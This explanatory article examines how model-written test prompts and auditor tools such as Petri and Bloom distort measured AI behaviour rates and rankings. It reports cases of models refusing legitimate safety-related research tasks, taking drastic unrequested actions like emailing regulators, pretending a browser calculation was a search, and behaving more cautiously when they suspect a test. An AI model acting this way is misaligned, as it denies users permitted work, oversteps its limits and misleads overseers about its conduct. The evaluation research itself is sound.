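# Using one language model to write test prompts for another, and how this can distort the results

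## Why one model is used to test another, and what can go wrong

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. Researchers learn how a model behaves by sending it messages and studying the replies. Increasingly, another language model writes those messages. This is cheap and fast, and developers now cite the results when they release new models. Its weakness is that models write different messages than people do, which can change the replies.

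Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model flatters distressed users, for example by telling a man who has just walked out of his job that he was brave to do it. She has no real messages from such users, so she asks a second model to write 1,000, sends each one to the model she is studying, and counts the flattering replies. If she counts 300, the model flattered the user in 30% of her tests. The rate for real distressed users may differ, depending on how closely the generated messages resemble theirs.

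The model she is studying is the *target model*, or target. The model that writes her messages is the *prompt writer*, or writer, which may be a different model or another copy of the target. A prompt is any input to a language model, and each of her 1,000 messages is a *proxy prompt*, a test input that a model writes to stand in for one a person would have written. A *natural prompt* is an input that a real user wrote for their own purposes, not for a test. If a paid tester tries to bait a chatbot into insulting him, his prompts are not natural, even though a person wrote them. "Proxy prompting" has no settled meaning, and *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated defence against attackers who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions.

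Two invented messages illustrate how natural and proxy prompts can differ. A person might type, "cant sleep. she left tues, was i wrong to text her mum". A model asked to write as a distressed user might produce, "I've been feeling really overwhelmed since my partner left on Tuesday, and I keep wondering whether I was wrong to contact her mother. I just need someone to tell me I did the right thing."

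Both people want to know the same thing, but their messages differ in *style*, meaning the wording (length, politeness, spelling, formatting and completeness) as distinct from what is asked. The longer message also has a higher *signal load*, a working term for how many cues to the thing under test a prompt contains and how obvious they are. Its writer names the distress and asks outright for reassurance, while the reader of the short message has to infer both. The longer message also fits the feeling, the backstory and the temptation to flatter into two sentences, which is a little too neat. A target might take that neatness as a *test cue*, a feature suggesting that the conversation is a test and not real use.

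### Why the practice spread

The first reason for having a model write test questions was the expense of human testers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argued that this expense limits both how many failures the testers find and how varied those failures are. For comparison, it used a set of 2,598 conversation-opening questions from paid human adversaries. The paper's model generated half a million questions, and adapting it to target a new behaviour typically took a few minutes of trial and error.

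Numbers on that scale matter most for rare events. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a few hundred handwritten questions will probably miss it. Some situations also rarely appear in existing text. A writer model can produce such inputs on request, which Perez and colleagues count as a key advantage over searching old data. For example, a developer is unlikely to have many logs in which an AI agent discovers that its employer is hiding safety data, but may well want to know what the agent would do.

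Privacy is a more practical reason to use model-written prompts. Real messages from distressed people can contain names, diagnoses and details about relatives who never agreed to share them. A company may be unable to share these messages even among its own staff, and outside researchers depend on published collections. Model-written prompts avoid most of these problems, and anyone can inspect them.

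In the 2022 study, a team from DeepMind and New York University had a language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) picked out the offensive replies. A second paper from that year with Perez as first author, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, added multiple-choice questions about dispositions such as seeking power or wealth. Later tools let the model that writes the prompts conduct a whole conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one such tool, Petri, as open source in October 2025. *Petri* (2025) describes an *auditor*, a model that writes the user's messages over many turns and often makes up the results of the target's tools. Anthropic had already used such auditors for the system cards (the testing and safety reports published with a model)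 of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment (the check on whether a model acts as its developers intend) of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses Petri, and a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, has taken over its development. For the system card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 audit sessions on each model, starting from some 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. By September 2026 Anthropic was also using audit results in its marketing, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists the model's audit scores first among its safety claims.

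Over these years the purpose shifted from finding failures to measuring behaviour. Perez and colleagues were mainly searching for failures, and they point out that a search doesn't need perfect test questions so long as a few among thousands elicit harm. An offensive reply is worth knowing about whichever question produced it. They also note that if no question elicits harm, this is evidence of low risk only for the kind of questions tried. But a researcher who reports that a model flatters 30% of distressed users, or a developer who ranks its new model against its old one, is measuring behaviour, and unrepresentative prompts distort the result.

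### How the writer gets into the result

When researchers choose a model to write test prompts, they also choose, mostly unintentionally, the prompts' mix of topics, their style, how many signals they carry, and which cues suggest that they are a test. Each of these can change how the target model replies.

If the writer's mix of topics differs from that of real users, the measured rate of a behaviour can be wrong even though the target behaves the same way on each topic. Suppose that the target flatters half the people who write about a break-up and a tenth of those who write about money. If 80% of the writer's messages concern break-ups and the rest money, the measured rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If only 30% of real distressed users write about break-ups and the others about money, the true rate is 22%. Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that a biased writer will over-represent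 some topics and demographic groups. When they trained a writer to provoke offensive replies, its questions became extremely narrow, and in one version 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Their remedy for bias was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, so that small categories would at least appear, and to give the writer instructions aimed at particular categories. Generating more questions brings in rare topics but does not make their share of the set match real use. A researcher who knows the real mix can reweight the results, however, which makes topic the easiest of these distortions to correct.

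Style is harder, because it runs through every message. Anthropic told Petri's auditor to write in lowercase, with inconsistent punctuation and spelling, when it played a human. Words like "genuine" and "wondering" still appeared often, and the messages contained far more questions than people ask in real chats. A target may well answer a composed, articulate paragraph in the same style, with a rather therapeutic tone, and give the fragment about the text message a shorter, blunter reply. If flattery is more common in one kind of reply than in the other, the style of the prompts changes the measured rate of flattery.

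Signal load can make the prompts test something other than what was intended. In one set of Petri audits, Anthropic wanted to see whether a target that found wrongdoing inside an organisation would report it without being told to. The auditor sometimes set the target up as an assistant instead and then asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that reports wrongdoing after such a question may only be following a hint, and Anthropic concluded that the audit had become a test of instruction-following. The invented message above has the same defect, since "I just need someone to tell me I did the right thing" is close to an instruction to flatter. Obvious cues do not necessarily raise the rate of flattery, however. A target trained against flattery might detect an obvious cue and answer carefully, but miss a faint one and flatter the user.

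Signs that a conversation is a test can distort the results if the target acts on them. One Petri transcript contained messages dated 2024, from which a model with more recent training data could infer that the conversation wasn't live. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model says so. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raises the concern that an aware model acts more cautiously in a test than it would in use, so that the test overstates its safety.

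So the researcher's 30% depends on both the target's disposition (what it tends to do with the users she cares about) and the messages that the writer supplied. Suppose she repeats the study with a different writer and gets 18%. The target is the same, so something in the messages lowered the rate, but she cannot tell what, because the new messages may be shorter, vaguer and more often about money, all at once. A *confound* is a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that can also change the outcome, and here each feature of the prompts confounds the others. The problem is easier to overlook when every target writes its own test. Two models may then score differently because they behave differently or because they write differently, and she cannot tell which from the scores alone.

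Deliberately changing one feature of a test tends to change another as well. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the auditors' briefs and added a filter against implausible moves, both to remove test cues. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, which suggests that the original cues had not caused all of it. But several targets took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the edits had pushed the planted opportunities for such actions later into the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Some targets apparently missed or ignored these opportunities, so the drop was not clear evidence of better conduct.

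### Constant bias and bias that differs by target

Let the bias of a set of proxy prompts, for a given target, be the rate measured on those prompts minus the rate that the same target would show on natural ones. For two targets A and B it follows that

measured gap = true gap + (bias for A − bias for B).

Suppose model A really flatters 10% of distressed users and model B 20%, and the prompt-writing model's style adds 15 percentage points to each. The researcher measures 25% and 35%. This constant bias makes both figures much too high as estimates of what users will meet, but the gap between the models and their order are still correct. If the same prompts instead add 20 points to A and 2 to B, the researcher measures 30% and 22% and wrongly reports that A is worse. Bias that differs between models can reverse a comparison whenever the difference in bias is larger than the true gap and in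 the opposite direction. Some difference in bias is almost unavoidable near the ends of the scale, because a model that already flatters 95% of users has no room to gain 15 points.

Developers rely on comparisons between models' scores. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes its audit scores as valuable mainly for comparing models, and it said of the first Petri results that relative values are "generally informative". It reasons that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour at all, and that number is largely arbitrary. Every model faces the same scenarios, so this distortion affects them all. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the comparison also requires each model to react to the auditor's wording, hints and giveaways to the same degree, which a shared list of scenarios does not guarantee.

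Distortions from test prompts do not always affect all models equally. Anthropic deliberately varied the hints in its whistleblowing scenarios, adding remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this". In preliminary results, the remarks had a measurable effect on how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported the wrongdoing, but not on the other models it tried. An auditor model that tends to write such remarks would therefore distort the scores of only those two models. Models also differ in how often they say they suspect they are being tested; Opus 5 did so less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. In the first Petri comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest profile, but Anthropic expected some of Sonnet 4.5's scores to slightly understate its bad behaviour because of its evaluation awareness. With scores this close, even a small bias affecting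 one model could change which ranks first.

Using several models to write the prompts only partly helps. Anthropic averaged that comparison over five auditor models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. But the average still includes the effects of any quirks all five share, including differences in how the target models respond to them.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of bias that differs by target model. The auditor drafted and revised each of its moves until the conversation looked more like real use, and a judge model scored the concerning behaviour in audits with and without this revision. Revision raised the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it for GPT-5.5.

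Ahlqvist and colleagues attributed the split to differences between the targets, since the audits for all four had become longer, more gradual and less overt. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when the documents proved wrongdoing, someone bluntly ordered it to stand down and no human was within reach, a combination that never occurred in the more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had tended to refuse when the old audits announced the harm openly, and it went along more often when the harm was part of routine work. A copy of each target had supplied the feedback for its own audits, and GPT-5.5's feedback led the auditor to depart from its brief more than the others' did. But GPT-5.5's score also fell in the audits that kept to the brief, so these departures do not explain the drop. If the realistic audits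 are more accurate, a single correction for all four models would move GPT-5.5's score in the wrong direction.

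## Deciding what the test prompts must stand for

How closely proxy prompts have to resemble natural ones depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A test of flattery could support the claim that the target can flatter a distressed user at all, that it does so at a certain rate in real use, that changing one factor (say, whether the user mentions a therapist) alters the rate, or that one model flatters such users more than another.

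### Four claims and what each requires

One transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. The prompt only has to be something a user could plausibly send, even if it isn't typical, and it must not tell the target model to do the behaviour being tested.

A claim about how often a behaviour occurs requires a set of prompts that matches real use in every feature that affects the behaviour, and in the right proportions. Other features can be unrealistic, but the researcher seldom knows in advance which features matter.

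To find out whether one factor matters, a researcher needs prompts that differ only in that factor. The prompts can all be rather unlike real messages. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast the target model as a research assistant inside an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work would change the target itself, and whether the target worked alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 refused far more often when the purpose was safety-related, such as reducing a model's self-preservation. Whether the work would change the target itself made no overall difference.

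Even there, the auditor did not hold everything else fixed. Because it had instructions to look for misalignment, it sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them, which some target models refused. When the team removed the pressure to look for misalignment, refusals on the ordinary research tasks fell for Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for the Opus preview.

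For a ranking of models, the prompts may distort every score, provided that they distort the scores by similar amounts.

The same 1,000 prompts can be suitable for testing one claim but give misleading results for another. For example, suppose the user asks outright for reassurance in 900 of them and only hints at wanting it in the other 100, while real users mostly hint.

| Kind of message | Share of proxy prompts | Share of natural prompts | Model A flatters | Model B flatters |
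|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks outright | 90% | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| Only hints | 10% | 90% | 12% | 20% |

Model A flatters the user in 300 of the 1,000 tests, and any one of those transcripts is enough to show that it can. But the measured rate of 30% is more than twice the rate in use, which is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 12%, or 14%. Model B scores 20% in the test, which makes it look better than A, but it would flatter real users more often. The gap between 32% and 12% does show that asking outright makes A flatter more often, if the two kinds of message differ in nothing else.

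### Choosing a reference set

The researcher in this example could have avoided the mistake if she had known how real users write. To find out, she needed a *reference set*, a sample of natural prompts or conversations to compare with her proxy prompts.

The usual public choice is WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, where people could use them without an OpenAI account. In exchange, users agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, warns that most users probably had some connection to the IT community, and that anonymity may have attracted more toxic conversations.

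Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the periods studied, simple factual lookups made up 49% of Copilot conversations but only 17% of WildChat's. Some of this gap is probably because Copilot was part of a search engine. WildChat's later months also contain many prompts that fill in a fixed template, apparently sent by software. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. A researcher who keeps these prompts will be comparing her distressed users partly with automated requests, such as translation jobs.

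LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, is a weaker choice for this purpose. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), its users came to evaluate models, which means many of their messages are not strictly natural prompts. *RAW* (2026) points out that the release also lacks dates and user identifiers, so nobody can tell whether 50 similar messages came from one person.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through the "share" links of five chatbots. The conversations average 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat, and a moderation filter flagged 2.9% of the user turns as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat. But people choose what to share, and a man who has asked a chatbot whether he was wrong to text his ex-partner's mother is unlikely to post the exchange. The conversations are also unevenly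 spread across the chatbots, with 72% from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 from Claude.

A developer's own traffic is the closest match to the prompts its next model will receive, but outsiders can't see it, and it has gaps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. It also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and "temporary" chats, where people may well ask their most sensitive questions.

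Chat logs are of little use for testing agents that write and run code. Souly and colleagues instead used their own institute's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sessions came from real work, but only from one organisation and one model, Sonnet 4.5.

It matters which model produced a log, because the log includes that model's replies. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether coding sessions looked like tests. The choice of model that produced the session accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judgements, enough to change which judge appeared best at spotting tests. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend taking reference sessions from the judge's own model family.

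People paid to play a role can supply situations that logs lack, without exposing anyone's private life. But a tester who pretends that his wife has left him has to imagine how such a man would write, so his messages have much the same weakness as a model's. Human-written test questions also have faults of their own. Role-played messages can help show that a behaviour is possible, or that one factor changes it, but they don't show how often real users write that way. Donated chat histories come closer to showing that. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) used several years of conversations that 52 people donated through a tool designed to protect their privacy. The sample is small, but the messages are natural.

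### Reference sets go out of date

The way people write to chatbots has changed within a few years. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) examines 1,000 English prompts each from 2023 and 2025, taken from ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations. Language models labeled how the user made the request in each prompt, and the two linguists checked and corrected the labels.

The largest change was that users less often named the action they wanted ("summarize this article") and more often left it implied, for example by pasting in an article with no instruction. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Polite phrases also fell, from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%.

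Part of the drop came from follow-up messages such as "Try again", which were more common in the 2025 sample. Among opening messages alone, the share fell by 12.2 points, from 67.6% to 55.4%. The first sample had only 296 opening messages and the second had 251, so sampling error could move that figure by about 8 points either way. It is fairly certain that the share fell, but not by how much. Šekrst and Karlić also report no statistic for annotator agreement, and they studied only conversations that people chose to share.

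They can't tell whether individuals changed their habits or different people started using ChatGPT. Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data suggest that new users explain more of the change, since individual users changed very little over six months while the population changed about three times as much. Either way, proxy prompts matched to messages from 2023 will spell out the request too often to represent the users of 2025. A researcher can't correct for this by making every prompt vaguer, because Šekrst and Karlić saw the opposite trends in a preliminary sample linked to r/ChatGPT, a forum where people discuss prompting techniques.

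### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to predict a model's behaviour without writing any prompts. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies was their forecast of how often the model would misbehave in use. After release, they tested the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

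OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares replay with the company's "challenging prompts", real messages that had provoked misbehaviour before. Both methods apply to prohibited content, where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour, replay got the direction of changes this large right 84% of the time. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

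Replay looks weaker than those figures suggest when it is compared with a very simple baseline, which assumes that every rate stays where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that replay beat this baseline. Many rates had barely changed, and replay was more accurate on 8 of the 11 that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The team also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the outcomes, and corrected two errors in the comparison figures afterwards.

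Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the live product. Using the previous model's conversations instead of the new model's, with the same set-up, produced errors of at most about 2.5-fold. So messages a few months old were good enough for many purposes.

When the team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were older and came from a different population, the average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. With WildChat, the team could still identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat worked badly for agents, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use.

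Replaying an agent's work is harder because the files and websites it used have since changed. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' results. When that model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and past tool results, a judge model could no longer tell the replayed sessions from real ones.

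A reference set that is poor for estimating rates may still be adequate for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for anything misaligned in the replies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, whose scenarios are synthetic and often extreme. Of the 55 possible pairs of these models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

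Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about the dangerous behaviour Petri was built to find. The evidence is weaker for individual kinds of misbehaviour. WildChat's ranking of five OpenAI models had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

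### The case for artificial prompts

Experimental scientists often use artificial stimuli. A vision researcher may show people black and white stripes because she can change their spacing and keep everything else the same. Natural prompts vary in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. A result from one set of stimuli may not carry over to others, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the generalisation of language-model findings across prompts as "surprisingly limited". The remedy is to repeat the experiment with many wordings, which can all be artificial.

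Practical testing often doesn't need realistic rates either. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes using simulated customers to find broken tool calls in a customer-service agent before real customers encountered them.

Logs may also contain no instance of the behaviour that matters most. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it considers traditional tests better for rare, severe risks. Some situations may not have arisen at all. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would sabotage safety research, and they thought models were probably not yet doing work with such high stakes.

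For rare situations the researcher can divide the problem in two:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the target misbehaves when it does.

Artificial prompts can estimate the second quantity if the target would behave the same way in a real situation. They can't estimate the first, which has to come from logs or, failing that, from judgement. When the logs contain risky conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a disproportionate number of them and correcting the rate statistically.

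A reference set that contains no case of the behaviour is still useful for checking whether the surroundings of an artificial event are realistic. Souly and colleagues summarised their staff's coding sessions as tasks and had the auditor stage the same tasks. The best model tested picked out the staged version only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as staged, and the models often cited the high stakes as the reason. Better staging would not remove that clue, because the high stakes are part of what is being tested.

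## Having a model write the prompts

Once the researcher knows which users her prompts must represent, she can have a model write them in several ways, which differ mainly in how much she decides herself and how much she leaves to the model.

### Questions from a description and examples

The simplest procedure is to describe a behaviour and ask for questions that test for it. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used this procedure to test dispositions. For each of 16 topics, such as a desire for power, the researchers gave the writing model a description of the behaviour and a few examples they had written themselves. The model produced one multiple-choice question per request. In a separate request, a model decided which answer showed the behaviour, and crowd workers spot-checked the results. For other question sets, the researchers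 generated more questions than they needed and had a model filter them.

The researcher chooses the behaviour to test, the examples and the number of questions, while the model that writes the prompts determines who is asking, what has happened to them, how they word their message and how obvious the test is. Asked for a message that tests whether a chatbot flatters distressed users, the model might produce, "My girlfriend left me last week and I'm a wreck. I sent her mum a long message about how badly I was treated. I think that took courage. Do you agree?"

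This prompt is on topic, but because the brief asked for a test, the writer had the user supply the flattering answer ("that took courage"), which a real user might never do. Some of the published 2022 questions show a cruder form of the same fault, with a few answer options ending in notes such as "(DON'T PICK THIS)" that look like part of an answer key.

### Settings that change what the writer produces

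Examples show the model what format to use, but they can also change the tone of the prompts it writes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a model studies a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios and then plays the user in each. In one trial, it wrote sets of 100 political questions. Adding two politically charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions but did not change the mix of topics.

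The team also tested whether models favour their own work when they should judge neutrally. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1, the writer, sometimes asked the target to rank three research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. With one example, it labelled an option as the target's own work and asked the target to choose the best, and the measured bias rose. Further examples of the same kind added little. In the flattery study, if every example ends with a plea for reassurance, most of the generated messages probably will too. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for the tool's current version, recommends two to five examples that show different sides of the behaviour.

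Batch size is the number of prompts the writer produces in one request. When it writes one prompt per request, its earlier prompts are not in its context, and it tends to repeat the same few ideas. Some questions in the 2022 sets appear ten or more times. In a batch of 40, the writer can avoid repeating earlier prompts, though the later ones may copy the structure of the first few.

Temperature controls how often the model writing the prompts picks less likely words. The model raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the less likely one rises to 27% at a temperature of 1.4, which Perez and colleagues used, and falls to 6% at 0.5. A high temperature produces more varied wording and more nonsense. It does not make the prompts sound like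 a real user's, because it only makes the model's own word probabilities more even.

Variation instructions ask for a specific change, such as a new setting or a more impatient user. Bloom has a ready-made variation called "emotional pressure", which adds desperation or urgency to a request. A researcher studying distressed users might well switch it on, which would raise the signal load of every message it changed.

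Variations can also make a test look larger than it is. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 prompts are ten scenarios in five versions each. If the target's scores for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, an average over the 50 prompts is about as precise as an average over 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent prompts.

Some settings can change how targets rank against each other, as well as their scores. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-favouring bias and tested whether the ranking stayed the same when they changed the set-up. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in almost every set-up, while the order of the other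 three changed.

### Rewriting real prompts

The writer model can reword a natural prompt instead of inventing a user. The researcher then sets the situation and the request, leaving only the phrasing to the writer.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used this procedure to test whether models answer differently when a request contains wording that linguists associate with women. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 WildChat requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, one with hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives and "we" in place of "I", and one without these features. The prompts with these features got replies that were easier to read and less formal.

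Human annotators compared 60 of the rewrites with the originals and judged that 57 kept the same task. They rated the rewrites 3.84 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.37 for real prompts. GPT-4 wrote both versions being compared, so the lower realism affects both. If the study had compared rewritten prompts with untouched ones, the rewriting would have been a confound.

It is hard to change the wording of a request without changing anything else. In one published pair, the direct version starts "Compose an email" and the other starts "Let's compose an email together". A model could reasonably read the second as an invitation to collaborate, and the reply to it began by offering to help and proposing a basic structure.

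Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, measured how often this kind of drift happens. Their system rewrites users' messages in the voices of invented people, with separate settings for features such as capitals, punctuation, emoji and typing errors. They built it to produce training data, but a tester would face the same problem. By a lenient check, 96.6% of the rewrites preserved what the user wanted. By a stricter check for anything added, dropped or changed in scope, only about three in four turns kept exactly the same request. To attribute a change in flattery to style alone, a researcher would need to remove the remaining quarter.

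Doan and colleagues found that the best way to stop the writing model from overdoing the voice was to tell it to use at most two chat markers per message, such as a greeting, an emoji or slang. They also reject any rewrite less than half as long as the original, which prevents the model from dropping content but also rules out some very terse messages. Messages got longer when the invented person was supposed to write at length, but barely got shorter when the person was supposed to be brief.

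Suppose a real user had sent the invented message from the start, "cant sleep. she left tues, was i wrong to text her mum". A careful rewrite would be, "I can't sleep. She left on Tuesday. Was I wrong to text her mum?" A looser one might be, "I haven't slept since my partner left on Tuesday. Was I wrong to reach out to her mum for support?" The looser version adds a reason for his sleeplessness and a sympathetic motive for the text. If the target approves of what he did, it may be responding to that added motive.

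A prompt rewritten from a real message keeps far more of the real situation, including how little some people explain, than one written from a description. But rewriting can only produce situations that someone has already brought to a chatbot, and the researcher needs permission to use their messages.

### Generating from descriptions of real prompts

A researcher who can't reuse real messages can have one model describe them and another write new messages from the descriptions. Souly and colleagues did something similar when they summarised their staff's coding sessions as tasks and staged those tasks. This method preserves the original mix of topics, and the new messages need not contain anyone's private details if the descriptions leave them out.

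The researcher controls the topic, the request and any other details she has the first model record. The model that writes the prompt still chooses the wording, so its usual style can reappear. For example, a description may say that a man asks whether he was wrong to contact his ex-partner's mother, but leave out that he asked in twelve words with no apostrophes.

Even when a model tries to reproduce a particular user's message, the result can sound less like a user. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judge model scored 998 real WildChat messages and a model's reconstructions of them for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and the reconstructions 2.94. In direct comparisons, the real message won 63.2% of the time, lost 11.8% and tied the rest. The gap was largest for the pacing of information,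 which would fit a model putting the whole story into one message.

Noting a prompt's length, spelling and missing context in the description should help. Another option is to train the writer model on natural prompts so that it learns their wording directly.

### Auditors that run a whole conversation

The procedures described so far can produce a fixed list of prompts. An auditor instead starts from a *seed instruction*, a short brief on what to test, and writes each message after reading the target's last reply. To test for flattery, the seed instruction might be to play a man whose partner has just left him. He has texted her mother and wants to be told he was right.

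Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the steps. The auditor writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), declares any tools the target can use and sends the first user message. The target replies, and the auditor writes the next message or makes up a tool's result, such as the contents of an email inbox. The target sees only what the auditor sends it, not the seed or the auditor's plan. This continues until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. A third model, the *judge*, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each quality of interest. The judge also rates the audit, including how plausible the scenario was.

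Suppose the auditor opens with "she left tues. i sent her mum the whole story and now i feel sick". The target replies kindly but suggests giving the family some space. The auditor might then answer, "so you think im pathetic". A single prompt can't test whether the target would stick to its advice after a reply like that.

The auditor may also use *rollback*, which returns the conversation to an earlier point. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but not in the target's, so the auditor can use it to choose a different message. It might try, "texted my ex's mum to say thanks for everything. that was a nice thing to do right", and the target might warmly agree. But this message describes a different and more harmless act, so agreeing with it may not be flattery.

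Meridian Labs' worked example has this problem. The user is near the start of a manic episode and wants to empty his savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target objects, the auditor can roll back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. In the illustrative verdict, the judge gives the target 6 out of 10 for sycophancy, partly because it overlooked warning signs in the original message. If the rollback removed that message, the new branch did not contain those signs, and the judge should not penalize the target for missing them.

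In an audit, the researcher fixes the seed, the models and the turn limit, and the auditor model determines nearly everything else. Because the auditor adapts to each reply, two targets given the same seed can have quite different conversations.

A more detailed seed leaves less to the auditor. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at varying one that a person had written. Its early auditors tended either to browbeat the target or to give up after one refusal. Anthropic suggests naming the behaviour in the seed, which can make the auditor more reliable, but warns that the auditor may then push the target towards that behaviour unrealistically. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added background to many seeds because auditors had been filling the gaps with implausible details.

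### Writers trained to elicit a behaviour

A researcher can also train a writer to find prompts that produce a stated behaviour in the target. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, calls such writers investigator agents. Roughly, the writer proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a scoring model rates whether the reply shows the behaviour. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce prompts like the successful ones.

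The researcher chooses the behaviour and how to score it, and training determines the prompts. This can uncover failures that nobody thought to look for. But training rewards any prompt that elicits the behaviour, which is why the questions from Perez and colleagues' trained writer model became so narrow. Researchers can also reward natural wording and variety, but training still favours prompts that succeed, regardless of how common they are in real use.

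### How filters and selection change the rate

Nearly every pipeline discards some of the generated prompts. Removing duplicates and broken questions is mostly harmless. Keeping only prompts that "clearly test" the behaviour is riskier, because the clearest tests usually have the most obvious cues.

Suppose the writer produces 1,000 messages, of which 300 ask outright for reassurance and 700 only hint at wanting it. The filter passes 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, leaving 270 and 140, so the share that asks outright rises from 30% to 66%. If the target flatters 32% of users who ask outright and 12% of those who hint, as model A did in the earlier example, its measured rate of flattery rises from 18% to 25%, even though the filter doesn't use the target's replies.

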